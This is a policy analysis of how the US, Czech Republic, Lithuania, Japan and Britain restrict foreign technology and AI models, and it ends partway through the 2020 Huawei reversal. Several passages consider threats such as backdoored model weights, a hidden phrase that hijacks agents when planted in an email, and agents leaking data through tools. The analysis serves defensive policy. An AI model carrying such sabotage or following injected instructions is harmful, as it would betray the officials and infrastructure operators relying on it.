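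### Data exposure as a measure of risk

Data exposure is a good test when the main worry is a leak. The danger then depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the developer can obtain it, so a simple chatbot can be as dangerous as an agent. The test also covers most agents that work inside government systems, since an agent can hardly manage an agency's cloud account without reading some of the agency's data.

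The June draft's preference for American models did not distinguish between uses that process government data at very different levels of autonomy. It would have applied equally to a summarizer of public notices and an agent that can delete servers. GSA's March draft partly addressed autonomy by requiring every AI system to let the government intervene and to summarize the intermediate steps behind its output, but these duties were no stricter for systems that could do more damage.

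The final clause's larger gap concerns agents that do harm through what they write, regardless of what they have read. It covers the offline summarizer, which is fairly safe, but generally does not cover the coding agent if a contractor uses it in-house and delivers only the code.

GSA could close much of this gap by also covering any model that writes code for a federal system or changes the system's settings, whatever data the model sees. Contractors would probably object, because many of their programmers use such tools every day. A lighter version could require contractors just to name the agent and its base model, and apply restrictions only to code that handles logins, payments or permissions.

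## Czech and Lithuanian rules on connections to China

GSA's final clause applies when a model handles government data, wherever that data goes. Czech and Lithuanian rules depend more on whether someone in China can receive data from a system or control it remotely. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state devices but exempted copies of its models that run locally and cannot connect to the company. Lithuania lets solar parks keep their Chinese equipment as long as Chinese companies cannot switch it off.

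### The Czech warning about DeepSeek

The Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) issued a warning about DeepSeek on July 10, 2025. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) covers the company's apps, websites and other products, including the programming interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to DeepSeek's servers. It applies to devices, including phones, that access critical information infrastructure, the systems behind essential services, or "important information systems," all of which are categories in Czech law. For example, if an engineer at a power company logs in to a regulated system from a work phone, the warning applies to the DeepSeek app on that phone.

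NÚKIB rated the threat "High," which on the official Czech scale means likely to very likely. *Warning* (2025), by Masaryk University's cybersecurity team, describes NÚKIB's step as precautionary because it is based on long-term risks rather than a specific incident.

Most of the reasons concern what happens to users' data. According to NÚKIB, DeepSeek's mobile app almost certainly collects everything users give the chatbot and stores it on servers in China, where the authorities can access it. The iPhone version sends some device data unencrypted. Days after DeepSeek launched R1, security analysts found an open database behind its web service that held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

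The other main reason is Chinese law, which requires companies to support state intelligence work. Technology manufacturers also have to report security holes to a Chinese ministry within two days and may not tell foreigners about them. NÚKIB adds that a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been attacking a network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. NÚKIB has weaker evidence of closer ties between DeepSeek and the government. It cites the founder's presence at a symposium hosted by China's prime minister and the company's offices in state-backed technology districts, but many successful Chinese companies probably have similar connections.

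Homeland Security later gave similar reasons for its order against DeepSeek, and they also fit the hosted service much better than a downloaded copy. But the Czech agency limited its warning to the hosted service.

### What the warning requires

Under the warning, which is not a ban, operators of regulated systems had to include the threat in their risk analysis and then choose security measures to match the result, according to NÚKIB's guide for the organizations concerned, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025). In the Czech method, risk depends on the system's importance, its vulnerability to the threat and the likelihood of the threat, and the warning fixed only the likelihood.

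A hospital might have one network for patient records and another for its waiting-room screens, both covered by the law. It would have to rate the DeepSeek threat as High for both, but because a leak from the first would do far more harm, it could block DeepSeek completely there and do less on the second. In this respect the warning works like a tiered rule, although blocking a website is so easy that most hospitals would probably block it everywhere.

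The NÚKIB guide recommends asking staff whether they have used DeepSeek, searching network logs for it, blocking its web addresses and letting people install only approved software. These steps will find the app on a nurse's phone but can easily miss DeepSeek inside another company's product, because the supplier's server may send the request to China without it ever crossing the hospital's network. Contracts are more useful in that case. Operators of regulated systems had to consider the risk when choosing suppliers and write the resulting requirements into their contracts, and Czech law does not treat this as an unlawful restriction on competition.

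An EU regulation gave cloud companies and other digital service providers a looser duty to take the warning into account. A business outside the cybersecurity law had no duty to consider the warning and could keep using the app.

### The separate ban for the state administration

Ministries had no such choice, because the Czech government approved resolution 537 on July 9, 2025, the day before NÚKIB published its warning. The resolution gave ministries and other central authorities 30 days to make sure that nobody in their administration used DeepSeek's products for official work on state-owned devices (NÚKIB, 2025).

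The resolution has more legal force than the warning, and the authorities covered by the resolution are exempt from the warning's duties. A power company subject to the warning could in principle analyze the risk of some minor use and accept it, but a ministry bound by the resolution could not. The ban does not cover an official's private phone, though NÚKIB advises people in high political or public positions not to use DeepSeek's products at all.

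The ban and the warning contain the same exemption for local models. A Czech ministry may therefore use DeepSeek's weights to summarize old letters on an offline computer. The Pentagon and American civilian agencies would have to delete the same weights unless they obtained a waiver or an exception.

### Testing the exemption for local models

The warning does not cover security testing and research. It also excludes DeepSeek's open-source language models, "the entire source code of which is publicly available and analysable," if they run locally and cannot communicate with servers that DeepSeek or its affiliates use.

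If a hospital runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server, the company never receives the hospital's prompts, so the Chinese authorities cannot demand them from it. The security holes in the phone apps do not matter either, because the hospital does not use the apps.

The condition about source code is harder to make sense of. A programmer who reads source code carefully has a fair chance of spotting a line that copies patient files to a stranger. DeepSeek publishes the code that runs its models, but a model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can read in this way, and DeepSeek does not publish its training data.

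On a strict reading, the Czech condition might exclude every DeepSeek model, and the exemption would then cover none of them. The agency clearly meant it to cover something, so published weights are presumably enough to meet the condition. In that case "analysable" is too strong a word, because an expert can examine the weights for months and still miss a backdoor.

The condition about servers also has a gap, since it covers only those that DeepSeek and its affiliates use. Someone who built a model to steal data would probably send the data to a server rented under another name, perhaps in Frankfurt, rather than to an address registered to DeepSeek. Blocking DeepSeek's known addresses stops employees from opening the chatbot out of habit, but it does not stop software designed to leak data. It is safer to block all outside connections except the few that the system needs.

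Masaryk University cautions that "even a local model can send HTTP requests" (the messages that browsers and other programs use to fetch web pages) unless the user blocks them. These requests come from software installed around the model's weights, such as a search tool, a chat window that loads an image from a link, or a program that checks for updates. The weights alone cannot send them. If a model writes a search query containing a patient's name, the search tool sends that name to the search company.

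This is fairly good news for the hospital, because its technicians can inspect and restrict ordinary software much more easily than they can inspect a model's weights. Masaryk University suggests network rules and domain name filters. Network rules are more dependable, because a program can get around a domain filter by contacting a server through its IP address.

### What stays in the weights

Cutting a model's connection to China does not remove sabotage already in its weights, so the model can still distort a summary or write insecure code. NÚKIB also describes DeepSeek's political slant, much of which persists in local copies, but not as part of its formal justification for the warning.

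One of the agency's reasons applies to local copies too. If DeepSeek discovered a phrase that reliably hijacks agents built on its model, and the Chinese rule on security holes covered that discovery, the company would have to tell the state and could not tell foreign users. An attacker who learned the phrase could put it in an email, and a local agent that read the email would be as vulnerable as a hosted one.

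The larger problem is that the exemption does not depend on what a model can do. A summarizer whose results a clerk reads and an agent with administrator credentials for the hospital's network both qualify, as long as neither can reach DeepSeek. With the invented figures from the first section, the exemption treats an expected loss of $50,000 the same as one of $20. The hospital should still limit the agent's permissions because it has a general duty to manage its risks, but the warning gives it no particular reason to do so.

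The agency could fix much of this by also requiring that an exempt model hold no credentials and that no program act on its output automatically. The summarizer would remain exempt, but the hospital would have to count the agent as a High threat and decide what to do about it.

### The September warning on data and remote administration

On September 3, 2025, the agency issued a second, much broader warning, this time not aimed at any one company. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) covers the transfer of system and user data to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the remote administration of technical equipment from there. It also covers transfers to companies based in those places and administration by them. The warning therefore still applies to data moved to a server in Frankfurt if a company based in Beijing runs that server.

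The threat rating is again High, and operators of regulated systems again had to use it in their risk analysis. NÚKIB cites the same Chinese laws as before and China's record of cyberattacks. It also cites a study of thousands of academic papers in which Chinese researchers simulated attacks on European and American power grids. Such papers are weak evidence of bad intent, since engineers who want to protect a grid run similar simulations.

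The September warning lists solar inverters, internet-connected cameras, health technology and smart meters as examples of risky products. It is not specifically about AI, but it applies to Moonshot's hosted service, which the July warning did not, since that covered only DeepSeek and its affiliates. A regulated operator that sends data to Moonshot has to treat the transfer as a High threat. If the operator also lets Moonshot's hosted model change settings on a Czech server, that is arguably remote administration by a Chinese company. A downloaded copy of Kimi that runs on the operator's own machines involves neither data transfer to Moonshot nor remote administration, so it needs no exemption.

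In reasoning that goes further than the warning itself, NÚKIB writes that most states, including the Czech Republic, lack the capacity to verify the security of technological products regularly and effectively. Inspecting complex devices is not enough, so buyers must also ask whether they trust the manufacturer and the legal system it operates under. For critical infrastructure, the agency calls it essential to use only manufacturers from countries with a similar political, legal or business environment.

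This argument fits poorly with the exemption the agency had given local models two months earlier. The agency says the argument applies especially to products the manufacturer can manage remotely, for example to deliver updates, and a downloaded model has no such link. But specialists are probably even worse at verifying a large model's weights than at verifying a camera. If a power company should not rely on inspection when it buys a camera, it should not do so when it gives a DeepSeek agent control of its network.

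### Lithuania's law on remote control of power plants

Lithuania's parliament voted in November 2024 to restrict Chinese access to the control systems of solar parks, wind parks and energy storage. The law covers companies from any country that Lithuania's National Security Strategy lists as a threat, including China. These companies may not have access that would let them remotely change a plant's output or turn it on or off, according to *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*, published by ESMC, a trade group of European solar manufacturers. ESMC had campaigned on the risk of remote access, and its members compete with Chinese manufacturers.

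The law applies only to sites with an installed capacity above 100 kilowatts, or about 250 solar panels of 400 watts each. The Government of Lithuania's *Aiškinamasis raštas*, an explanatory note to a later amendment, confirms this threshold. New projects had to comply from May 1, 2025, and existing ones by May 1, 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024). Trade publications often call the provision Article 733, but it is Article 73³, which parliament inserted after Article 73 of the electricity law.

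The duty falls on whoever runs the plant, which makes the law easier to enforce than a duty on a manufacturer in China. ESMC reports that grid operators must refuse to connect a new plant that does not comply. If a plant fails to comply after receiving its permit, the national energy regulator can issue a binding order to the company that runs it.

In 2026 the energy ministry proposed changing this procedure. Under the draft, the Government of Lithuania's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026), the grid operator would report specific failings to the regulator and to the company running the plant. The regulator would assess the report and then issue the order. The draft would also extend the procedure to sites above 100 kilowatts that do not need a permit.

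### Keeping the equipment

Neither the September warning nor the Lithuanian law requires anyone to remove Chinese equipment. According to the public broadcaster LRT (2024), the Lithuanian energy ministry told parliament that it would not ban Chinese equipment or make operators scrap what they had already installed. Operators had to add safeguards instead. pv Europe's *Lithuania rising cyber attacks test resilience energy networks* reports that Lithuania had considered a complete ban and dropped it, and that low prices helped make Chinese technology common there. A ban would have been expensive. Many of the inverters in Lithuania come from outside the EU, mainly from China, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar power program. Few solar parks can deliver any power without inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses.

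Cutting off the manufacturer also makes it harder to update the inverters' software. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the law covers manufacturers' remote access for updates, maintenance and changes to settings when no third party is involved. Presumably, then, a Lithuanian company can install updates on the manufacturer's behalf.

Lithuania's law prevents a manufacturer from choosing the moment of an attack, so nobody in China should be able to shut down every large solar park in the country with one command during a crisis. But an inverter's software could already contain an instruction to shut down on a certain date, or a Lithuanian technician could unknowingly install one with the next update. A backdoor in a downloaded AI model poses the same problem because it needs no command from the developer.

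The 100-kilowatt threshold also leaves out small sites that matter only in combination. For example, 10,000 houses with 10 kilowatts of rooftop panels each would have a combined capacity of 100 megawatts, and a manufacturer with remote access to all the panels could switch them off at once.

Most of the danger from an inverter probably comes from its remote connection, since the device does one narrow job and engineers know what normal operation looks like. A model does much more varied work, so more of the danger is in the weights. Suppose the owner of a large battery near Vilnius lets an AI agent decide when to charge and discharge it. If the agent runs on the servers of Moonshot, a Chinese company, Moonshot can affect the battery's output, which is the kind of control the law forbids. If the owner downloads Moonshot's Kimi model and runs it on site, Moonshot has no access and the law probably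 does not apply. But the model can still turn the battery on and off, which the law prevents its developer from doing.

The Czech exemption would allow the same arrangement with a DeepSeek model at a Czech power plant. To make it safe, the owner would need a separate controller that enforces fixed charging limits regardless of the model's output, and perhaps also a model from a developer with less reason to want a blackout.

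## Procurement rules that grade AI by use and not by origin

The Czech exemption treats a summarizer and a network agent alike as long as neither can reach DeepSeek. Japan's ministries instead rate each use of generative AI by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would catch it, and they are mostly free to choose the model. American agencies also have extra duties for AI with serious consequences, and they have a general preference for American products.

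### How Japan identifies a high-risk use

Japan's Digital Agency, which oversees government IT, wrote the rules with two other ministries. A government council approved them on May 27, 2025, according to *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2025). The council approved a revised version on June 12, 2026, and most of it took effect on September 1.

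The current text, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), includes a one-page form with three questions:

- Could an error in the output have serious consequences in this kind of work? Examples are work that affects basic rights, safety, property or a company's business, and work that requires a professional license.
- Who will use the system: the general public, particular outsiders who know enough to judge its output, or officials?
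- Will someone judge whether the output is sound before using it?

A project probably counts as high risk if errors could be serious, if the general public will use the system, or if nobody will judge the output. A system that answers emails automatically is therefore high risk even if only one ministry uses it and the emails are trivial. A service that helps registered users find suitable government programs and then sends them to the official page can be low risk.

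The form is only a guide, and officials are supposed to look at how people will use the system. For example, checking the output is more useful if it links to its sources.

The question about serious errors corresponds roughly to D, the damage, in the formula from the first section, and the question about judging the output corresponds roughly to u, the chance that a bad output takes effect unchecked. Nothing on the form corresponds to p, the probability that the model carries sabotage, which is the term the developer's origin would affect.

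### The question about data that Japan dropped

The first edition, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), also considered whether a system stored, learned from or handled confidential or personal information. A summarizer for old letters could have counted as high risk just because the letters contained names and addresses.

The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), a set of slides for the advisory board that reviews the rules, proposed dropping this question. Government systems must already restrict access according to how sensitive their information is, so an AI system should be about as likely to leak information as any other system.

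This makes sense for an offline summarizer, which cannot send the letters anywhere, but is less convincing for an agent with an internet connection. Access controls that limit who may open a file do not necessarily stop an agent with permission to read it from sending it to someone else. The old question at least drew attention to agents that handled confidential files, although it did not cover whether they could send them out.

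Under the 2025 flowchart, low-stakes work inside a single ministry could count as low risk even if nobody checked the output. The slides also proposed that such uses always count as high risk. The board's secretariat argued that once the rules covered agents, nobody could yet generalize about the effects of unchecked output. The final revision adopted both changes.

Both editions of the Japanese guideline exclude systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information about national security and public order. The guideline therefore does not show how to protect these systems, which are among those a foreign government would most want to sabotage.

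### Who reviews the risky projects

In Japan, each ministry's chief AI officer and the staff planning a project decide together how risky it is. If the project is probably high risk, the officer must report its purpose and safeguards to an advisory board, which can include outside experts as well as officials. The Digital Agency runs the board with help from the AI Safety Institute.

The board only advises, and the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level. The Digital Agency wants ministries to go ahead even with high-risk projects if they are useful and have suitable safeguards. The OECD reports that all 25 national ministries were using generative AI by September 2025, so a board that had to approve every use would probably have caused delays.

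Ministries also have to report a system that may have become high risk after its launch. For example, a summarizer may get an email account after its approval and become high risk because it sends out summaries that nobody has read. The reporting rule helps in such a case, but somebody still has to notice the change.

One weakness is that the chief AI officer is responsible for both promoting AI in the ministry and controlling its risks. An officer who wants a project to start quickly has some reason to accept answers on the form that understate the risks.

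### What the Japanese rules require of agents

The first edition left agents out. The revision brings them under the advisory board and the incident-reporting system but sets few specific requirements for them, because ministries do not yet use agents much.

One of those requirements concerns autonomy. A ministry that offers a system in which staff can build their own agents must either restrict agents that act without anyone judging their output or make staff report them before use. An employee could still build an agent that drafts replies for approval, but would at least have to report one that sends replies no one has reviewed.

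The form rates the job a ministry gives an agent, which may be much smaller than what the agent could do, because it has no question about access. Suppose an official uses an agent to delete duplicate files and approves each batch. The form rates this use as low risk because the work is low-stakes, only one ministry uses the agent and a person checks its output. Yet the agent might have an administrator's password for the ministry's whole cloud account. If the agent were sabotaged or hijacked, it could use that password for something else, and the official would never see a request to approve it.

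The guideline's procurement checklist, which has 33 requirements for suppliers, does cover permissions. Under security, it suggests giving the software that directs a model and its connected systems only the permissions they need, so that an attack does less damage. For systems that must be highly reliable, it suggests a separate control interface that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. Both measures are also good protections against sabotage, but they are examples that ministries need not require.

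### Suppliers and overseas services

Ministries have to consider foreign services mainly because of where the data goes. Officials generally may not give confidential information to a public chatbot that requires only acceptance of its standard terms, and they need permission to use it even for other work.

For cloud services that handle confidential information, ministries normally choose from a government list of services that have passed a security assessment. The Digital Agency says that once a cloud company has registered its AI platform, it need not register the individual models on it. A ministry could therefore find a Chinese open-weight model on an approved platform even though no one has assessed that model for the list. Assessing the platform is reasonable protection against leaks to the developer, but it does not protect against sabotage in the weights.

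The guideline refers to a February 2025 notice about DeepSeek and other generative AI, and tells agencies to consult the National Cybersecurity Office before deciding whether to use such services, even free ones. It does not ban them. The stated risk is that a foreign government could censor or seize data on servers in its territory. That risk does not apply to a copy running offline in Tokyo, but the text does not make clear whether a ministry must still consult the office about one.

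The checklist also refers to the developer's home country in an item on harmful bias and discrimination, which suppliers of systems for the general public normally have to limit. It lists that country's AI rules as possible evidence, since they may restrict what the model can discuss. A ministry could use this to ask about Chinese censorship rules, but the item concerns bias and would not normally apply to an agent that only officials use.

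Suppliers must also be able to name the model they use and its version. This helps, but a product name doesn't always identify the base model. For example, a supplier could have answered "Composer 2" without mentioning its base model, Kimi.

### The American memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems.

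Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of dams and power grids. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Japan similarly treats work where errors could be serious as high risk, even if someone checks the output.

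The requirements for high-impact AI are much stronger than the Japanese board's advice. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people a way to appeal decisions where appropriate. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

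These duties increase with the consequences of an AI system's output. Like the Japanese form, the definition has no separate test for the passwords or tools a system has, so an agent with a trivial job but excessive permissions could again fall outside the category.

Under M-25-22, agencies should use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as they can. GSA's March draft clause turned this preference into a ban on all other AI. The memorandum's preference is no stronger for high-impact uses. It applies equally to a model that summarizes public notices and one that controls a dam, although a dam operator has far more reason to care who trained the model. The memorandum also bars suppliers from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

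### Cyber agencies' guidance on industrial equipment

In December 2025 the American cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners gave more specific advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. The guidance covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning.

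In their guidance, the agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to build in failsafes so that critical equipment keeps running if the AI fails. They believe language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. They also favor sending data from the control network to the AI system over giving that system permanent access to the network.

An AI system that only receives readings from a dam can give a bad recommendation, but it cannot open the gates. This protection works for a model from any country. But the guidance is advisory, so an operator can ignore it without breaking a procurement rule.

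### Scoring the two uses

The table rates an offline summarizer, an infrastructure agent, and two harder cases between them. The American preference assumes that an agency buys the system.

| Use | Japan's current form | M-25-21 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summarizer of old letters, staff check the source | Low risk | Not high-impact | American preference |
| Same summarizer, sole basis for a port contract | High risk | Possibly high-impact | American preference |
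| Agent that deletes duplicate files with an administrator's password, each batch approved | Low risk | Probably not high-impact | American preference |
| Agent that controls a dam's gates | High risk | Presumed high-impact | American preference |

The port contract shows the main strength of grading by use. The software is the same as in the first row, but the Japanese form gives a different result because an error could seriously affect a company's business. The file-deleting agent shows the main weakness, and a question about access would fix it.

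The Japanese form and M-25-21 both treat the summarizer differently from the dam, but neither requires the dam's operator to use a model from a trusted country. The operator could comply with M-25-21 by testing a Chinese model and supervising it carefully, even though testing cannot rule out hidden sabotage. M-25-22 would only make that model a less favored purchase.

### Adding an origin check at the upper tiers

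A government could combine the two approaches by grading each use first and considering the model's origin only where the grade is high. The scheme below is hypothetical and is not existing policy in Japan or the United States.

It keeps the three Japanese questions and adds a fourth about the worst the system could do with all its passwords, tools and connections, even those it does not need for its job. The file-deleting agent would then move up a tier, unless the ministry gave it an account with less access.

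| Constructed tier | Example | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offline summarizer of old letters | Record the base model, no restriction |
| High | Summaries of bids for a port contract | Avoid a model if its developer's government has a stake in the result |
| Critical | Agent that controls a dam's gates | Use only trusted developers, except for isolated testing |

Rules on sending data to hosted services would stay separate and apply in every tier.

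Japan already has much of the administrative system this would require. Chief AI officers could add the base model and its developer to their reports on high-risk projects, and the National Cybersecurity Office could advise on them as it does on DeepSeek. The critical tier would need a binding rule, since the board can currently only give advice.

The invented figures from the first section show why the origin check belongs with the highest-risk uses. Suppose the check costs $2,000 and leads to a model that is one-tenth as likely to carry sabotage. For the ordinary summarizer, this cuts the expected loss from $20 to $2, so the ministry spends $2,000 to save $18. For the agent with access to valuable systems, it cuts the expected loss by $45,000. The check pays for itself once the expected loss exceeds about $2,200, as it also does when a summary is the sole basis for deciding a $20 million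 matter.

The low tier still needs the record of base models because many small uses can share one flaw. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular Chinese model, the government could use the record to find, within hours, every office that used it. Recording a model's name takes far less work than investigating its developer, although suppliers would have to name the base model as well as their own product.

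The government would also have to decide which developers to trust. It could borrow the Pentagon's definition of a covered company, which depends partly on where the company is domiciled. That is a crude measure of who might sabotage a model, but it does less harm when it applies to a few dozen dangerous systems than to every summarizer in the government.

Ministries would have a new reason to describe risky projects as safe, because a low rating would let them keep a cheap foreign model. On the form, an agent's access is harder to understate than its risk of serious errors, because a technician can list the passwords it holds. Someone outside the project should compare that list with the form before the agent starts work and whenever its permissions change.

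## British rules for Kaspersky and Huawei

Britain has twice restricted foreign technology most tightly where it could do the most damage, first with Russian antivirus software in 2017 and then with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. The antivirus advice stayed in place for years, but the plan for Huawei's 5G equipment lasted less than six months.

### Why antivirus software needs so much access

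An antivirus program has to read the files on a computer to find malicious ones. Its maker keeps sending it new signatures (patterns for recognizing malware) and often receives suspicious files from it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) on the Moscow-based antivirus company Kaspersky Lab explains that such software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the device.

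A malicious maker, or one under orders from its government, could copy files, install malware through an update, or delay a signature to leave a chosen customer open to attack. It could send a command at any time, so it would not need to build a trigger into the product.

SecurityWeek's *UK Warns Against Gov Use of Russia-based AV Companies* describes a 2015 case involving Nghia Hoang Pho, who worked for the US National Security Agency and had copied secret hacking tools onto a home computer that ran Kaspersky's software. The software may have uploaded some of the tools as suspected malware, and Russian intelligence may have learned of them that way and then hacked the computer. How Russian intelligence learned of the tools was still unknown in 2017. Kaspersky offered to let the US government inspect its source code, but an inspection could not have settled this, because the code does not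 show what happens to files after the company receives them.

### The American order and the British advice

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. According to Federal News Network, the department acted because the software had "broad access to files and elevated privileges." Under CISA's *BOD 17-01*, agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them.

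Each plan had to list the work that the affected computers did and the protections that removal would weaken, but agencies had to remove the software regardless of what the plan said. The order did not cover Kaspersky's training courses and threat intelligence, which presumably needed little access to agency computers. It also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The second exception is harder to defend, because that code may have the same access as Kaspersky's own software.

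In December 2017 Ciaran Martin, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote to the most senior civil servant in each ministry. He also reasoned from access, writing that antivirus software is highly intrusive and reports back to its vendor, and "that's why the country of origin matters," as CDRinfo quotes the letter. But his advice was much narrower than the American order, since he advised ministries never to use a Russian provider only for systems that process information classified SECRET or above, and for some less sensitive systems in a few departments. Security Affairs' *UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s letter warns against software* also covers the letter.

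Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, saw no compelling case for extending the advice to the wider public sector, companies or individuals, and did not want people "ripping out Kaspersky software at large." So a town council in Wales could keep the software, although a ticket office in an American national park had to remove it.

The British rule for Kaspersky depended on whose computer the software ran on. It could hardly depend on the level of access, because antivirus software needs nearly full access to any computer it protects. Martin wrote that the Russian state was not actively targeting the great majority of British people and organizations, who had more to fear from criminals. In the formula from the first section, the damage D might be large for a small company, but the chance t that anyone would use the access against it was tiny.

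The American approach has some advantages too. An intruder on one office computer can often move to others on the same network, and agencies could buy a competing antivirus product fairly easily. A rule for all civilian computers also spared officials from deciding which computers might interest Russian spies.

Alongside the letter, the NCSC gave companies a way to judge any product that depends on a cloud service. Herbert Smith Freehills' *National Cyber Security Centre issues guidance on cloud enabled products* lists four questions:

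- What information does the product regularly collect?
- What information is it capable of collecting?
- What changes can it make to the user's systems if the cloud service commands it to?
- What control does the user have over all this?

None of them mentions a country. They would work almost unchanged for an AI agent.

### From federal computers to a national ban

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Britain to broaden its advice, although the software had not changed. In a post that appears in ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services*, Levy told more organizations to reconsider their Russian products. These organizations included public bodies that the 2017 advice had not covered, companies that support critical infrastructure, and anyone providing services to Ukraine.

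Levy had no evidence that Russia intended to use commercial products to harm Britain. But Russian law already required companies to help the security service, and a war could increase the pressure on them. Levy considered Kaspersky's software safe for nearly all home users, and warned that rushing to replace a deeply embedded product could cause the damage a company was trying to prevent. Britain kept its tiered rules after Russia invaded Ukraine, but some organizations moved to a higher tier.

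In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky in June 2024 from providing antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the country. The Justice Department had asked for a review nearly three years earlier. Better Regulation's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban, Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* (2024) notes that the ban covers updates as well as sales, and was the first under a legal power over foreign technology that some now want to use against Chinese AI developers.

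Kaspersky had tried to avoid this by offering to change its American operations and staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that employees in Russia would still have technical access to customers' systems. The company already had internal rules on data, but its leaders could change them, and an engineer could get around them by writing a vulnerability into the code. The 2017 order had not covered other brands' products that contained Kaspersky software. The bureau also worried about these because buyers were less likely to know the software was there, as Cursor's customers were with Kimi.

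The bureau accepted that the software might protect its customers well but argued that this did not make the country safer, because Russia could still use the software strategically. This argument is compatible with Levy's advice to home users, since a government has to consider all the computers one company can reach at once.

### Britain's limits on Huawei

By 2020 Britain had long been managing Huawei as a supplier it distrusted. Since 2010 it had relied on a center in Banbury, owned by Huawei but directed by the NCSC, where engineers took Huawei's products apart to look for flaws. The center's oversight board reported in 2019 that Huawei had made "no material progress" on engineering problems from the year before.

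In advice published on January 28, NCSC (2020) nevertheless let operators keep using Huawei within limits. The advice was not legally binding, though the government planned to seek powers to enforce such rules. It applied to any "high risk vendor," a label that depended on a supplier's engineering quality, past behavior and market position as well as on its government. For these vendors it set out several limits:

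- Operators should keep their products out of the network's core functions.
- They should not use such equipment near certain sites that matter to national security, or in sensitive networks such as safety systems for critical infrastructure.
- In the 5G access network, which connects phones to the core, the vendor should supply at most 35% of base station sites and carry at most 35% of traffic.
- No network should contain equipment from more than one high risk vendor, and that vendor needed a risk plan that the NCSC had designed.

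The cap needed a percentage limit on traffic as well as on sites, because an operator could otherwise have put Huawei equipment in every city center and used it to carry most of its traffic. The NCSC chose 35% to balance the risk from Huawei against the risk of depending on too few suppliers, since Ericsson and Nokia were the only other large suppliers of mobile access equipment in Britain.

The NCSC wanted to decide case by case on voice systems, logs, backups and systems that gather a lot of personal data, rather than assign them to a fixed tier, because their sensitivity depended on how each operator had built its network.

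Government messages could still travel over public networks that contained Huawei equipment. The NCSC explained that government networks have their own protection and do not rely on the public ones for security. A ministry can likewise design its systems on the assumption that any output from a distrusted AI model may be bad.

### Can an operator separate the core from the edge?

In the core of a mobile network, the operator checks subscribers' identities, routes their calls and data, and calculates their bills. The edge is the masts and other radio equipment. Sabotaging the subscriber database can disrupt every phone on the network, not just those near one mast. The NCSC was certain that some attacks on British networks would succeed, so it wanted operators to build networks in which an attack could not spread to the most important functions.

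Australia had rejected this approach 17 months earlier, in August 2018. Some uses of 5G, such as remote surgery, need very short delays, and one way to achieve them is to process data near the user instead of in a distant data center. The Australian Government (2018) predicted that sensitive functions would gradually move toward the edge until the distinction between core and edge disappeared. It had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risk enough.

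Australia had traditionally confined risky vendors to the edge of its networks. Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, argued more bluntly in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (2018) that the distinction between core and edge "collapses" in 5G. A threat anywhere in the network, he argued, therefore threatens all of it. After looking for ways to protect networks that contained high-risk vendors' equipment, Burgess advised the government to exclude those vendors completely.

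Other experts were divided over the distinction between core and edge functions in 5G. *5G Cyber Security*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, found that the two remain technically distinct and called the British decision practical and realistic. CISA's *Edge vs. Core* describes the distinction as "increasingly less pronounced."

Britain and Australia may have disagreed less about the engineering than it seems. Britain's list named functions rather than places, and covered any core functions that later 5G standards might add. If an operator moved its data routing from a data center to a cabinet beside a mast, Huawei still could not supply the routing equipment. But that equipment would then sit next to Huawei's radio, with less physical separation than before. The British rule could still work after the change that Australia predicted, but only if operators kept checking which sites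 held sensitive functions.

Australia has kept its position. In guidance from May 2025, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) still describes the distinction as "disappearing over time." The center now argues that no controls will "completely" mitigate the risk, whereas the 2018 statement used the word "sufficiently." This is a much weaker claim, since hardly any security measure removes a risk completely. The guidance names no banned countries or companies. Operators have to ask whether a foreign government could give a vendor orders that conflict with Australian law, and the center concedes that some exposure may be unavoidable.

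### The July 2020 reversal

Britain abandoned its plan for a different reason, the US sanctions on Huawei's chip supply. On May 15, 2020, the US government barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei-designed chips to the company without a license. On July 14, NCSC (2020) told operators not to buy any 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of these sanctions.

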